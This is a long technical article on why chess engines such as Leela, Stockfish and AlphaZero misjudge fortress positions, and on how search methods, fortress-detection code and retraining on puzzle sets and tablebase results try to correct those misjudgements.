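White was one point ahead in material, but was attacking Black's king and about to win the pawn on h6. According to McShane (2025), in *Man and machine*, Stockfish rated the position as essentially a certain win for White. Leela then played 47...Qxf5, giving up its queen for a knight. White recaptured with the e-pawn and now led by seven points.

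The recapture also closed the board. White's own pawn on f5 now blocked its queen and rooks. Leela put its bishop on f6, where it stopped the pawn and helped guard e5 and g5. The other pawns blocked each other, so White had no open file or diagonal into Black's position, and White's king could not get in either. Black only had to move the king, rook and knight back and forth.

Stockfish manoeuvred until move 83, when it gave up a rook for the pawn on e5 and exchanged the other rooks. That gave the queen more room and let the f-pawn advance to f7, but Black's knight blocked the pawn and the bishop helped keep the queen out. The game ended in a draw after 132 moves. McShane calls the rook sacrifice White's only try and concludes that the fortress holds. No tablebase can confirm this, because 21 pieces were on the board after the queen sacrifice, but the barrier is simple enough to make the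 draw very likely.

Uski posted the game on TalkChess in *Nice queen sacrifice from Lc0*, and chess enthusiasts then ran several engines on the position. The estimates below are in pawns, from White's side, and assume that Black takes the knight.

| Engine | Search | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leela 0.31.2 | 5 positions | 1.18 |
| Leela 0.31.2 | 12 million positions | 1.02 |
| Stockfish 16.1 | 6.2 billion positions | 2.14 |
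| Stockfish 17.1 | About five minutes | 3.12 |
| Stockfish 17.1, after analysing the position at move 80 | 8.9 billion positions | 1.99 |
| Crystal, May 2024 build | 113 billion positions | 0.11 |

Leela's first estimate, made after searching only five positions, is the most informative because it comes almost entirely from the network. Searching 12 million positions barely changed it. Stockfish 16.1 searched more than two billion positions before it ranked the queen sacrifice above Black's other moves. Stockfish 17.1 also chose the sacrifice, which is the right move, but its evaluation that White was still more than three pawns ahead is doubtful.

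Leela's estimates also did not follow material. In a run with version 0.31.0, Uski found that Leela put White 0.85 ahead after Black's queen sacrifice and 8.27 ahead after 47...Nf6. A material count would strongly favor 47...Nf6 for Black, who keeps the queen and soon trails by only two points of material, compared with seven after the sacrifice.

However, Leela did not rate the position as a clear draw. Dann Corbit, who ran the ten-minute search, noted that its estimate stayed at about one pawn. Crystal, a Stockfish derivative with code for detecting fortresses, came much closer to zero, although its search took 27 minutes on 30 processor threads. Engines do not all use the same scale for their scores, so small differences mean little. Still, the best estimate came from special code and a very long search rather than from the largest network.

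Eelco de Groot gave another Stockfish derivative, Promenade, the position from one move earlier, before White's knight reached f5. Over six minutes of searching, its wrong estimate rose from 2.60 to 4.24, but none of the lines it displayed had Black reply by taking the knight.

These versions come from home analysis, and neither Uski nor McShane names the versions that played the match. Stockfish won the match as a whole.

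### A probable draw without search

The 2024 transformer example separates the network from the search more clearly. In game 189 of the 23rd Computer Chess Championship's rapid finals, Leela used a transformer with 190 million parameters and drew by building a fortress from a position that *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* describes as lost. Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers, who trained that network, then gave a position from the game to their larger network, CF-240M, which has 243 million parameters.

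CF-240M assigned a 92.8% probability to Kg7, the only drawing move. Without any search, it estimated that the defender had a 2.2% chance of a win, 76.3% of a draw and 21.5% of a loss. With a draw counted as half a point, the defender's expected score is 0.40, which would pass even the stricter limit that the Penrose researchers tried. Some of the estimated chance of a loss may come from defenders' mistakes in the training games.

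Stockfish evaluated the attacker's advantage at seven pawns after searching 11 billion positions, and its evaluation stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers equate an evaluation of three pawns with a winning chance of more than 99%. They do not say which version of Stockfish was used.

This shows that a network can rate a fortress as a probable draw before search, but not that its size was the reason. CF-240M trained on about 15 billion positions, more than twice as many as the fully trained AlphaZero in the Penrose test. It also learned from game results and has a separate output for draws, whereas Stockfish's network learns largely from search scores. Monroe and Chalmers also trained a network with 6 million parameters, but they report only the larger network's value for this fortress. The smaller network's value would be a better test of size, although it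 trained on fewer games.

Monroe and Chalmers also tested the effect of removing a single pawn. In another game against Stockfish, Leela, playing Black, trapped a White rook on b3 by advancing a pawn to b4. CF-240M gave Black a 40.3% chance of winning from the position before that move. With White's b2 pawn removed, the rook could no longer be trapped. Black's chance of winning fell to 17.1%, and the probability of playing b4 fell from 37% to under 5%. The position is not a fortress, but piece-counting would predict that Black's chances improve when White loses a pawn.

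### Leela's defence in 2020

Leela already had a reputation for judging fortresses well before these networks existed. It beat Stockfish 52.5 to 47.5 in the 2020 final of the 17th Top Chess Engine Championship. In *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal*, grandmaster Matthew Sadler attributes Leela's defensive success to active play and "a subtle appreciation of fortresses".

Sadler's main example is game 61, in which Leela chose a line that left it with a rook, a bishop and five pawns against a queen and four pawns. Leela rated the position as close to equal, while Stockfish's estimates ranged from clearly better for White to winning. The game was a draw, and Stockfish also failed to beat Fat Fritz, another neural-network engine, when Sadler had them play from the same position.

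Sadler describes White as nominally ahead in material, but the usual count gives each side 13 points, so that count alone cannot explain Stockfish's error. A small neural network cannot explain it either, because Stockfish did not have one yet. Sadler (2025) notes in *Whole-board play!* that Stockfish still used its "Classical" version in the following season. The game therefore compares a trained network with an evaluation written by people.

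### Games that point the other way

In 2018 the grandmaster Andrew Tang used fortresses to save draws in three of his eight bullet games against Leela, in which each player had one minute for the whole game. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero* reports that all three draws came under the 50-move rule, on moves 89, 164 and 170.

Leela was using network 125, an early version, on a GTX 1060 graphics card. The project had played about 7.5 million training games by then, compared with the 500 million in CF-240M's dataset. The games against Tang left little time for search, so they mainly tested what the network had learned. The network did not stop Tang from building his barriers.

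But the long shuffling does not show that Leela evaluated its position as winning. Leela could not offer or accept a draw at the time, so it had to play on even if it evaluated the position as equal. Lichess does not report Leela's evaluations of these positions, so the games are better evidence of weak play than of a wrong value estimate.

According to an informal report, Leela judged a composed fortress no better than Stockfish did. In that position, White has extra pieces that cannot get in, and Black can keep moving the king. The report includes no scores or engine versions. A position composed to confuse engines may be very different from anything in Leela's training games, while the April 2025 fortress came from normal play.

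More recent games show Leela making the opposite error. In the 27th Top Chess Engine Championship final, which Stockfish won with 35 wins, 18 losses and 47 draws, two games ended in fortresses with a rook against a queen. *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), a blogger's account of the match, reports that Stockfish rated one of them as winning for a while. But in game 84, Leela had only an apparent fortress, with a rook and bishop against two rooks. Its king and rook protected a pawn on f7, and its bishop on the long diagonal held back White's king and pawns.

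Leela's estimate fell close to zero during the long manoeuvring that followed, while Stockfish's search favoured White. On move 74 Stockfish forced the bishop off the diagonal and went on to win. In game 94, Stockfish had found a win by move 64, with eight pieces left. Leela's estimate did not begin to change until move 71, and the game ended in a tablebase win for Stockfish.

These two games matter because a network that rated too many difficult endings as draws would appear to recognize the fortress in the April 2025 game but would misjudge game 84, where the barrier could be broken.

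### What selected games can establish

Most of these games drew attention because the engines disagreed and the outcome was striking. If both engines judge a fortress correctly, or both get it wrong, there is no disagreement to report. The number of known cases in which Leela was right is therefore weak evidence of how often it is right. CF-240M's fortress is also weak evidence of how often that model is right, because Monroe and Chalmers picked it as an example.

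Tests that report results less selectively show no clear advantage for large networks. AlphaZero solved fewer positions than Stockfish 15 on the Penrose set, despite its larger network. Sadmine and colleagues avoided hand-picked positions, but they counted wrong moves instead of wrong values.

A fairer comparison would take a set of games and collect every position that meets a fixed rule, such as a large material lead with no capture or pawn move for 30 moves. It would include barriers that later broke, and compare the raw values of both networks before comparing the engines' searches. Training large and small networks on the same games would separate the effect of size from that of training data.

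No 2026 report appears to test how well current Leela networks or Stockfish 18 or 19 judge fortresses. Monroe and colleagues report that Leela with their transformers beat Stockfish in a knockout final and won two other tournaments, but they tested its strength with games and puzzles. Stockfish remains stronger overall. One rating list had it at 3652 and Leela at 3444 on 19 April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* reports that a newer engine took Leela's usual place in the 2026 championship final. These results don't show which engine judges fortresses better, because an engine can misjudge a fortress and still win the match, as Stockfish did in April 2025.

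*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does show that a large network can overrate a defence. It examines how BT4, one of Leela's transformers, handles a position in which White can checkmate immediately. Without search, BT4 gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers traced the mating move's low probability to features that gave too much weight to defensive possibilities around a pawn on g2. This is again a single chosen position, and it concerns the policy. A search of one move is enough to find the checkmate.

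## How search corrects or preserves a wrong value

Search can correct a wrong value by reaching a position whose result is certain, such as checkmate, or later positions that the network evaluates more accurately than the current one. In most fortresses, search takes a very long time to reach either.

### Averaging values or following the best line

Each simulation in Monte Carlo tree search follows moves down the tree to a new position, and the program adds the network's value for that position to the record of every position on the path. At each step, in position *s*, the program follows the move *a* with the largest sum

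*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *U*(*s*, *a*)

*Q* is the average of all the values found so far through that move, from the viewpoint of the player making it. *U* is an exploration term:

*U*(*s*, *a*) = *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

Here *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of simulations that have tried it, *N*(*s*) is the number that have passed through the position, and *c* is a constant. *U* is large for a promising move that the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as the search tries the move more. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move it has tried most often. As Haque and colleagues point out, *Q* comes to dominate the sum as the search goes on, so a long search depends much more on the value network than on the policy network.

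Suppose White can enter a drawn position that the network values at 0.98. After one simulation, the move's average value is 0.98. If the network correctly gives 0 to all the positions that follow, the average drops to about 0.01 after 100 simulations. If it gives them 0.98 as well, the average is still 0.98 after 100 million simulations.

The error also spreads to earlier positions. If 900 of 1,000 simulations enter the drawn position and the other 100 follow a move with an average value of 0.50, the position before it gets 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.50 ≈ 0.93. This is −0.93 from Black's side, so the search steers Black away from that earlier position even if reaching it is Black's only way to draw.

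Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side plays its best move. A position's value is therefore the estimate at the end of one line, not an average. The search also skips moves that cannot affect the result, which in the best case lets it search twice as deep with the same amount of computation.

The two methods react differently to a single unusual value:

| Situation | Alpha-beta | Average with equal simulations |
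|---|---|---|
| Black has ten replies: nine have a value of 0.98 for White, one has 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| White has ten moves: nine have a value of 0, one has 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Every move has a value of 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

If one reply saves Black and the network values it correctly, alpha-beta finds the draw as soon as it examines that reply. In Monte Carlo tree search, the average value for White falls only as the simulations choose that reply more often. If the network overvalues one of White's moves, alpha-beta backs up the wrong value at once, while the average starts low and rises as the search returns to that move. If the network makes the same mistake throughout the search tree, neither method corrects it.

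### Two slow corrections in Leela's search

One position that Haque and colleagues studied comes from the pawn-against-rook ending (KPkr). White has a king on c4 and a pawn on c7, one step from promotion. Black has a king on a5 and a rook giving check from b4. Kd3 and Kd5 win, but Kc3 only draws.

After Kc3, Black can reply Rb6. If White then promotes to a queen, Rc6+ attacks the king and queen together. White has to take the rook, which is stalemate because the White king covers b4, the Black king's last free square. Promoting to a rook avoids the stalemate but leaves a drawn ending. After Kd3, the White king does not cover b4, so this defence fails.

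Leela's network gave Kc3 a value of 0.9144 and Kd3 a value of 0.8501. The policy also gave Kc3, the wrong move, a slightly higher probability, 32.3% to 28.4%. The value difference of only 0.064 has a large effect on where the simulations go. If the averages stayed at those values, *c* were 1.5 and the search considered only these two moves, about 1,380 of 1,600 simulations would go to Kc3 and 220 to Kd3.

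In the actual search, the average for Kc3 stayed highest for 6,000 simulations. Leela did not switch to Kd3 until about 12,000, fifteen times the number it used for each move in training. Part of the delay occurred because Leela chooses the move with the most simulations, so Kd3 had to overtake Kc3 in simulations after its average became higher.

In the other case, a queen and rook against a queen (KQRkq), both the policy and the values were right at first. White's king is on d5, queen on g1 and rook on e7, and Black's king is on a8 and queen on f5. White is in check and can win with Re5 or Kd4. The network gave Re5 the highest probability and the highest value, and Re5 remained the search's top choice for the first 36 simulations.

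Then the average for Kd6, which only draws, became the highest. From simulation 3,753 to simulation 80,187, the most-tried move was Kc6, another draw. Leela settled on a winning move only after that, and chose Kd4 instead of its original move. The first value of Re5 had been a good guide, but the values of the positions below it pulled its average down. A search of 800 simulations would have chosen a drawing move. Such a position in a training game would have taught the policy the wrong move, because the policy is trained to match the search.

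A third position, with one pawn on each side (KPkp), shows how search can correct a wrong value. White wins by advancing the d-pawn, but Leela at first chose a king move that draws. In the main winning line, both sides promote, and White then gives three checks, the last of which wins Black's new queen. The network evaluated the early positions in this line as only slightly better for White, but its value for White rose above 0.99 once the queen was about to be captured. The search reached those later positions at about 2,200 simulations, which sharply raised the pawn move's average value, and Leela chose the move from 2,700 simulations onwards.

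Haque and colleagues found that deeper search eventually overcame such value errors in the three- and four-piece endings they analysed. White could win these positions, and the winning lines led to a promotion or a capture whose importance the network's evaluation reflected, whereas a fortress has no such event for search to find.

### Why fortresses resist search

The stronger side in a fortress can shuffle its pieces for up to 100 single moves, counting both players' moves, before anyone can claim a draw. Even with only two choices at each move, there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, lines of that length. A search therefore stops during the shuffling and uses the network's value for the position it has reached. That position has the same barrier and material as the first, and most of the pieces are on the same squares, so a network that misvalued the first position will probably misvalue this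 one too. In the April 2025 fortress, searching 12 million positions changed Leela's estimate by less than a fifth of a pawn.

Early versions of Monte Carlo tree search had some protection against this. They valued a new position by playing random moves from it to the end of the game, so every value came from a finished game. Guid and Bratko suggested in 2012 that this kind of search might be able to detect fortresses, but said this was unproven. Random play is a poor test of a barrier, though, because a random defender soon breaks it. AlphaZero's search dropped the random games and relies on the network alone, so its values in a fortress need not depend on any finished game.

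Repetition gives the search some exact values, because engines usually score a line as a draw, or 0, when it returns to an earlier position, without waiting for the third occurrence. But the attacker can avoid repeating. If another waiting move still has a value of 0.98, alpha-beta chooses that move and the draw score has no effect. In Monte Carlo tree search, the draw score lowers the average a little and sends later simulations to other moves. Either search returns a draw score only when the attacker has run out of new positions.

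How soon that happens depends on how many pieces can move. In the 2017 Penrose position, Black's bishops share 26 dark squares, which allow at most 26 arrangements of one bishop, 325 of two, and 2,600 of three. The search must combine each arrangement with the possible squares of White's king. This helps explain why engines found the draw quickly with one bishop and struggled with two or three.

The half-move clock helps the search correct a wrong value late in a game. With the clock at 80, the search has to look only 20 single moves ahead to find that the game can end in a draw. Stockfish also reduces its evaluation as the clock rises, by about half at the limit.

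The attacker can also reset the fifty-move clock, and an engine that wrongly evaluates its position as winning has a reason to do so. A contributor to the TalkChess thread *Idea for recognizing fortress/encouraging progress* warned that engines trying to avoid the draw this way make pointless sacrifices, which often turn it into a loss. The contributor got better results with the engine Joker by raising the bonus for pawn moves once the clock passed 50 single moves. Joker tried reversible moves first and pushed pawns only if those made no progress.

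Tablebase lookups are the most reliable way to correct a wrong value. When a search reaches a position with few enough pieces, the engine can replace the network's value with the exact result. For example, if an engine is considering an exchange that leads to the corner fortress with the wrong bishop, the tablebase shows a draw immediately after the exchange, even if the network badly misjudges the ending.

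Tablebase lookups help much less with larger fortresses. Engines normally make them right after a capture or pawn move, because Syzygy results assume a half-move clock of zero, and a fortress may go on for 50 moves without either. The Penrose position has 17 pieces, so the search would have to go through ten captures to reach a seven-piece table. Lookups are more useful for showing whether a sacrifice or exchange breaks the barrier. But a tree search averages each exact result with other values, thousands of which may be wrong.

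### Using a flat estimate to detect a fortress

Guid and Bratko proposed a method for identifying fortresses that uses the fact that search keeps returning the same wrong estimate in them. In a fortress, unlike a won position, the estimate should stop changing beyond a certain depth, and several different moves should get almost the same score because they all lead to the same shuffling.

Guid and Bratko ran two leading engines of the time, Rybka and Houdini, on 12 positions that Mark Dvoretsky's *Endgame Manual* identifies as fortresses, at search depths from 2 to 20 single moves. Both engines' estimates levelled off in all 12 positions, though Houdini's fluctuated slightly. In one simple fortress, Rybka's five best moves had nearly equal scores from depth 9 onwards. Rybka's score for the locked Petrosian–Hazai position also held steady, at about 6.8 pawns.

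However, an estimate can also stay flat in a winning position. In another position from Dvoretsky's book, White can break Black's seemingly impassable barrier with 1.g4, giving up two of the three remaining pawns. White answers a capture by the f-pawn with f5 and a capture by the h-pawn with h5. Rybka's normal search did not select 1.g4 even at depth 30, and the scores of its preferred moves stayed flat.

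This happens partly because alpha-beta saves time by not calculating an exact score for every move. Once it has a good move, it only needs to show that the others are no better. A move that gives up a pawn looks worse at first, so the engine may spend very little time on it. When Guid and Bratko made Rybka calculate an exact score for every move, 1.g4 became its first choice at depth 17.

A sign of the win appeared much earlier, between depths 2 and 10, when 1.g4 scored lower than other moves but its score was rising. Guid and Bratko therefore recommend a second step when the best line stops improving: the user should have the engine score every move and look more closely at any move whose score rises with depth. On their computer, Rybka took less than ten seconds to score every move to depth 12.

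All 12 positions were supposed to be fortresses, so they do not show how often the method would mistake a win for a fortress. The paper includes an example of this error. From depth 4 upwards, an older version of Rybka gave every won position with a rook against a lone king the same score, 4.92, unless the search was deep enough to reach checkmate. At depth 10 it failed to win 19 of 100 such games within 50 moves, although checkmate was never more than 16 moves away at the start. At depth 2, where the scores varied, it won every game.

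A flat score may mean that the stronger side cannot make progress, or only that the evaluation does not measure progress. The second problem could be worse for a value network that predicts results, because a network that already gives White 0.98 in a won position has almost no room to raise its estimate as the win gets closer. Leela's prediction of how many moves remain might be a better signal, since it should keep falling in a real win.

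### Fortress code in Crystal and Stockfish

Programmers have considered building the flat-score test into engines. In the TalkChess thread *Endgame fortress handling*, Tsvetkov proposed calling an endgame a draw if the score favored one side by more than three pawns but had not risen by more than half a pawn in ten moves. The rule would apply only when less than a quarter of the original piece value, excluding pawns, remained. Tsvetkov expected it to make engines look less foolish without making them stronger.

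The rule would also have misjudged many of Rybka's won rook endings as draws, because a constant score of 4.92 meets all its conditions. Tsvetkov conceded that one of the example fortresses, with two knights against a queen, might be faulty because the queen could get in.

The programmer H. G. Muller objected in the same thread that an engine should not need to search 20 single moves to recognise such positions. He wanted the evaluation to check for warning signs that are quick to detect, such as a trapped king, long interlocked pawn chains or an attacker with nearly all its value in one piece. The engine would run a more detailed check only if it found such signs. This resembles the older practice of coding known draws as exceptions, and Tsvetkov thought there were too many kinds of fortress to cover this way.

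Crystal is the best-known engine with special code for the problem. Joseph Ellis derived it from Stockfish and first published it in August 2019. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Crystal* page, it concentrates on solving difficult positions and includes fortress detection, meant to stop the engine from treating a blocked position as a win. Neither the wiki nor Ellis's announcement of a 2020 update explains which features the code looks for.

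Crystal's good results may not all come from its fortress code. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Crystal also tries to avoid oversights caused by cutting off lines too aggressively, and a search that keeps more lines may find a draw that Stockfish misses. On the Penrose set, Crystal's lead over Stockfish 15 shrank from 12 percentage points to 2 when both engines had ten times as much time. To isolate the fortress code's effect, a tester would have to run Crystal with only that code switched off.

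No Stockfish maintainer appears to have explained why the project has not adopted Crystal's code. The most likely reason is that Stockfish normally accepts a new feature only if it wins more games than the existing version, and recognising a fortress often does not change the result. Ellis, posting as jhellis3 (2020), reported in *Crystal Update* that the version's changes as a whole caused no apparent loss of strength and perhaps a small gain, but this is not evidence that the fortress code alone would pass. In Tsvetkov's thread, one contributor recalled a Stockfish patch that gradually lowered the score when there was no progress, and Tsvetkov replied that it had failed its tests.

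Stockfish has accepted a change to its handling of fortresses when the change won games. The patch *Detect fortresses a little bit quicker* dates from when the engine still used its hand-written evaluation for positions with a large material advantage. The developers knew this evaluation was poor in some fortresses, so the engine gradually switched to the neural network when a line consisted of shuffling. The patch made the switch happen sooner so that the search would waste less time on those lines.

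In the slower of the two main tests, the patched version won 2,326 games, lost 2,143 and drew 69,147. The gain was about 0.9 Elo and took more than 73,000 games to establish. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the patch became obsolete when Stockfish 16 removed the hand-written evaluation.

The latest approach, correction history, is more general. It records how far the network's estimates differ from what the search later finds, and adjusts the estimates of similar positions, such as those with the same pawn structure. Stockfish's developers say that version 18 evaluates fortresses "significantly better" than earlier versions because of search improvements that include correction history. The technique suits fortresses because the pawns usually stay fixed while the pieces move back and forth. If the search finds a draw in one part of the tree, it can lower its estimates elsewhere without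 searching every line to the end. But it must first find a lower value somewhere, and it may not in a fortress with many free pieces.

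## Retraining on fortress positions and drawn endgames

Search does not change the network, so a barrier that produced a wrong raw value will produce one again. Training can change the raw value. When Google DeepMind trained AlphaZero on games starting from the positions it had misjudged, its solve rate on the Penrose set rose from 3.64% to 96.23%. But training on some fortresses barely helped with a barrier that was not in the training positions.

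### Practice from the puzzle positions

Zahavy and colleagues used their faster training setup for this experiment. Half of the training games began from the normal starting position, and the other half began from a random position in the Penrose set or the Challenge set, a collection of 15 puzzles that test the program's choice of moves instead of its values. The program received no solutions and learned only from the results of its games.

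The 68 puzzles shared half the games, so each puzzle began about 1 game in 136, and Penrose positions began about 39% of all games. If games from every start were about equally long, each puzzle supplied around 12 million of the run's 1.6 billion training samples. In the earlier worked example, only 1 training position in 50,000 was a fortress. Errors on positions from the puzzles now made up a large part of the training loss, so training pushed the network strongly to correct them.

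A solve rate of 96.23% means the program solved 51 of the 53 positions. Only 46 are draws, so it must have solved at least five of the seven wins and losses, which it could not have done if it had just learned to rate every strange position as a draw.

The retrained network's raw values, computed before any search, also improved. The researchers published these values for two Penrose positions, and in both the network predicted a draw after White's correct moves.

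The network's design and loss function were unchanged, so neither had prevented it from learning these answers, but ordinary self-play had not supplied the examples. However, the network was tested on the same positions it was trained on, so one that had only memorised the 53 answers would have scored just as well.

The program's solve rate on the Challenge set rose from 11.76% to 76.47%. A puzzle counts as solved only if the program finds every move of the solution, and missing an early move can keep it from ever practising the later ones. The researchers added later positions from the solutions as starting points, which raised the rate to 88.23%. Choosing moves more randomly early in each game raised it to 94.11%. Neither change affected the Penrose score.

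### Starting with the half-move clock partly used up

Zahavy and colleagues then varied the half-move clock, which had been 0 at the start of every puzzle. In the final run, which kept the two earlier changes, puzzles also began with the clock at 20, 40, 60 or 80. The program solved all 53 Penrose positions, including the last two.

A late clock shortens the defender's task. Suppose a half-trained defender breaks its own barrier on 5% of its moves, and the attacker never resets the clock with a capture or pawn move:

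| Clock at the start | Defender's moves until the draw | Chance that the barrier holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 8% |
| 20 | 40 | 13% |
| 40 | 30 | 21% |
| 60 | 20 | 36% |
| 80 | 10 | 60% |

Most games that start with the clock at 0 would teach the network that the fortress loses, while most that start at 80 would teach it that the fortress draws. The network receives the clock as an input, so it can learn the late positions first. In a game that starts at 60, the search can then reach positions near 80 that the network already values correctly. This helps the defender choose moves that keep the barrier, so more of these games end in draws, and the same process can repeat for games that start at 40, 20 and 0. Zahavy and colleagues say only that varying the starting clock should make draws easier to learn, and they did not trace these steps.

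A network could also learn something much less useful, that a high count on the 50-move clock means a draw whatever is on the board. Michael Simkin complained of roughly this in Leela, in Oreopoulos's 2018 forum thread *Train for endgames separately*. Leela's score could stay near +3 for 40 moves of a completely drawn ending before falling as the 50-move limit approached. If AlphaZero's test positions started with the clock at 0, it must have learned more than this. The published list gives no clock readings, which suggests that they did. Still, the gain was two positions, which could be due to chance differences between training runs.

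The same kind of change lowered the estimates of drawn endings from about 2.5 to about 0.2 in Kappe's endgame network, Ender. Its self-play games started from prepared endgame positions and used six-piece tablebases. Kappe gave 10% of the starting positions a random clock value from 0 to 99, and no other change had helped the evaluations as much. The improvement required very few late starts, since only about 2% of the starting positions would have had a clock of 80 or more.

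Kappe gave no matching figures for won endings, which are needed to check whether the network simply lowered all its estimates, since that would also bring the drawn ones closer to zero. In principle, training with a varied clock helps the network learn to tell fortresses from positions with a quick win, which are still won at a clock of 80.

### Familiar barriers and an unfamiliar one

To test whether AlphaZero had done more than memorize the answers, Zahavy and colleagues split the Penrose set in two ways, each time training on 36 positions and testing on the other 17.

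| Held-out positions | Related positions in training | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 17 chosen at random | Yes, for most of them | 15 of 17 (88.24%) |
| The 2017 Penrose position and its 16 variations | None with the same barrier | 2 of 17 (11.76%) |

The first result is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "draw" would also be expected to score about 88%. A random 17 positions from this set would contain about 15 draws. The researchers do not say which two positions the program missed.

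The second result is more informative. Of the 17 positions in the 2017 family, 15 are draws, as are 31 of the 36 positions the program trained on. If it had learned the crude rule that locked, lopsided positions are usually draws, it would have solved most of the family. It may have learned nothing from the other 36. The ordinary network already solved 3.64% of the whole set, or about two positions, and they could be the same two.

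One of the 36 families, in which White has up to nine light-squared bishops, relies on nearly the same idea as the 2017 position, that bishops cannot attack squares of the other colour. A person who understood the 2017 fortress would probably see this one quickly. The program was trained on the 2017 position and still failed on this family, so it probably did not learn a general idea of a fortress.

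Each test has only 17 positions, so each position accounts for 5.9 percentage points. The positions are not independent, because the second test uses 17 versions of one barrier and is closer to a single trial. If they were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 64% to 99% for the first test and from about 1% to 36% for the second, and chance would be a poor explanation for the gap. Zahavy and colleagues give one figure for each split, with no repeated training runs, and they did not repeat the test with a different family held out. The result is a clear failure to transfer to one barrier, but it does not give a failure rate for new barriers in general.

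Ender had a similar limit on the number of pieces it could handle well. An early version beat a general Leela network by 144 wins to 94, with 162 draws, in games that started with 12 pieces. It had not trained on positions with 16 pieces, and Kappe (2018), in *Ender 62 Released*, wrote that it "gets confused with too many pieces". A tester who tried 16-piece positions found that the general network seemed to dominate even with a quarter of Ender's thinking time.

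### A team of players trained to differ

Practising on the test positions is only possible for someone who already knows where the errors are. Zahavy and colleagues therefore also tried to widen ordinary self-play, with a program called AZ_db. One network plays as a team of ten, and an extra input sets which player it is. The main player is rewarded only for results. The other nine also get a reward for placing their pieces differently from their teammates:

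*r* = (1 − (‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖ / ℓ₀)³) · φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

Here φ describes the current board, ψᵢ is the average board in player *i*'s games, and ψⱼ is the average for the teammate whose play is most similar. The product of φ with ψᵢ − ψⱼ is large when the pieces stand where player *i* puts them more often than player *j* does. The first factor falls to zero when the two averages are a distance ℓ₀ apart and is negative beyond that. This stops the players from diverging ever further and playing worse as a result.

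AZ_db played as many training games as AlphaZero, and neither started any from the puzzles. With the full training setup, they solved these shares of the Penrose set:

| | 1 million simulations | 100 million simulations |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 40.88% | 45.28% |
| AZ_db, main player | 40.88% | 50.31% |
| AZ_db, player chosen from the search results | 41.51% | 49.69% |
| AZ_db, any player correct | 43.40% | 54.72% |

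The main player's five-point lead amounts to fewer than three positions, and it disappears with the shorter search. The researchers trained each program only once in this setup, so the lead could be due to chance.

In the 54.72% figure, a position counts as solved if any of the ten players gets it right. This overstates the team's ability, because there are only three possible answers and ten differing estimates will sometimes include the right one by chance. The result is also useful in practice only if there is a way to pick the right player for each position, and the best selection rule did no better than the main player alone.

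Zahavy and colleagues report that some players solved Penrose positions that AlphaZero could not, without training on them. This fits their view that the positions are too far from AlphaZero's usual games. But more variety led to a few more solved positions at most, whereas nearly the whole set had been solved after direct training on it.

### Tablebase results in Leela's training data

Leela's developers had the same shortage of good examples in ordinary endgames. Simkin blamed the random "monkey moves" in Leela's training games, since one such move is often enough to lose a drawn ending. Simkin argued that the games therefore contained too few draws, so Leela rated drawn endings as wins and exchanged good positions for them.

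Simkin wanted to switch off the random moves from some point in each game. The developers later tried a version of this on a small network, with no randomness in the endgame. According to Leela Chess Zero's *What's going on with training!* (2019), this network was clearly weaker than the previous test network. That comparison was of playing strength, so its handling of drawn endings may still have improved. Kappe had found a related problem when training a network on perfect tablebase play, which produced too little variety in positions and moves.

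Another contributor to the thread, Nico van Dijk, suggested training the value on an average of the game result and the searched value, which would dilute the effect of a blunder. Simkin objected that the searched value was also +3 in these endings. *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation* (Cyanogenoid, 2018) compares training on searched values to distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher. In a fortress, the teacher would often have the same wrong value as the student. Leela's developers tried mixing the game result and the searched value, along with another change, and the network was about as strong as the one before.

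Tablebases avoid this circularity because their results do not depend on the network. killrducky presented correcting recorded game results as an alternative to reducing the randomness. The server made the corrections, so volunteers did not have to download the tablebases.

The value loss uses the tablebase result instead of the game's final score. Suppose White exchanges into the corner fortress in 100 games, and Black later blunders and loses 40 of them. Final scores would give the positions before the exchange an average target of 0.40, whereas with the tablebase result the target is 0 in all 100 games.

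The new target can still differ from a position's true result. A 20-piece position is labeled with the tablebase result of the first small ending the players reached, so mistakes made on the way can change the label. If the defender breaks its own barrier in a drawn 17-piece fortress and is lost by the time five pieces remain, the training data records the fortress as a loss.

The 2018 procedure only partly covers even the corner fortress, because positions after the exchange take their result from the tablebase lookup after the next capture or pawn move. If Black shuffles correctly for 20 moves, then blunders with Kf8 and allows the pawn to advance, the lookup gives a White win. Every position since the exchange is then labelled a White win, although Black was holding the draw in nearly all of them. The network would learn that exchanging into the fortress draws, but it could still learn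 too high a value for White in the fortress itself.

The correction caused a problem in won endings, where every position counts as a win even if the player makes no progress, so the value gives little guidance on how to finish. A user in the thread where Kappe described Ender blamed the correction for Leela's tendency to shuffle its pieces and win only when the 50-move limit was close. Consulting tablebases during play had caused a related problem. Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018) describes how Leela might give up material in a position with a 99% chance of winning to reach a six-piece tablebase win, then fail to win it unaided.

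The developers nevertheless extended the method, giving the network that won the 15th Top Chess Engine Championship extra training with seven-piece corrections. They were unsure whether it was stronger than the latest network from the main run. The correction program is still in use, and Leela Chess Zero's *LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.0* lists changes that let other software use the program's code.

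### Finding the misjudged positions

Engine builders need another way to find a network's errors in positions that tablebases don't cover. Kappe's method for Ender compared the network's raw value with Stockfish's searched value, both on a scale from −1 to 1, and selected positions where they differed by at least 0.5. Ender then played training games from these positions. The method used Stockfish's values to select positions but not as training targets, so the games could still show that Stockfish was wrong.

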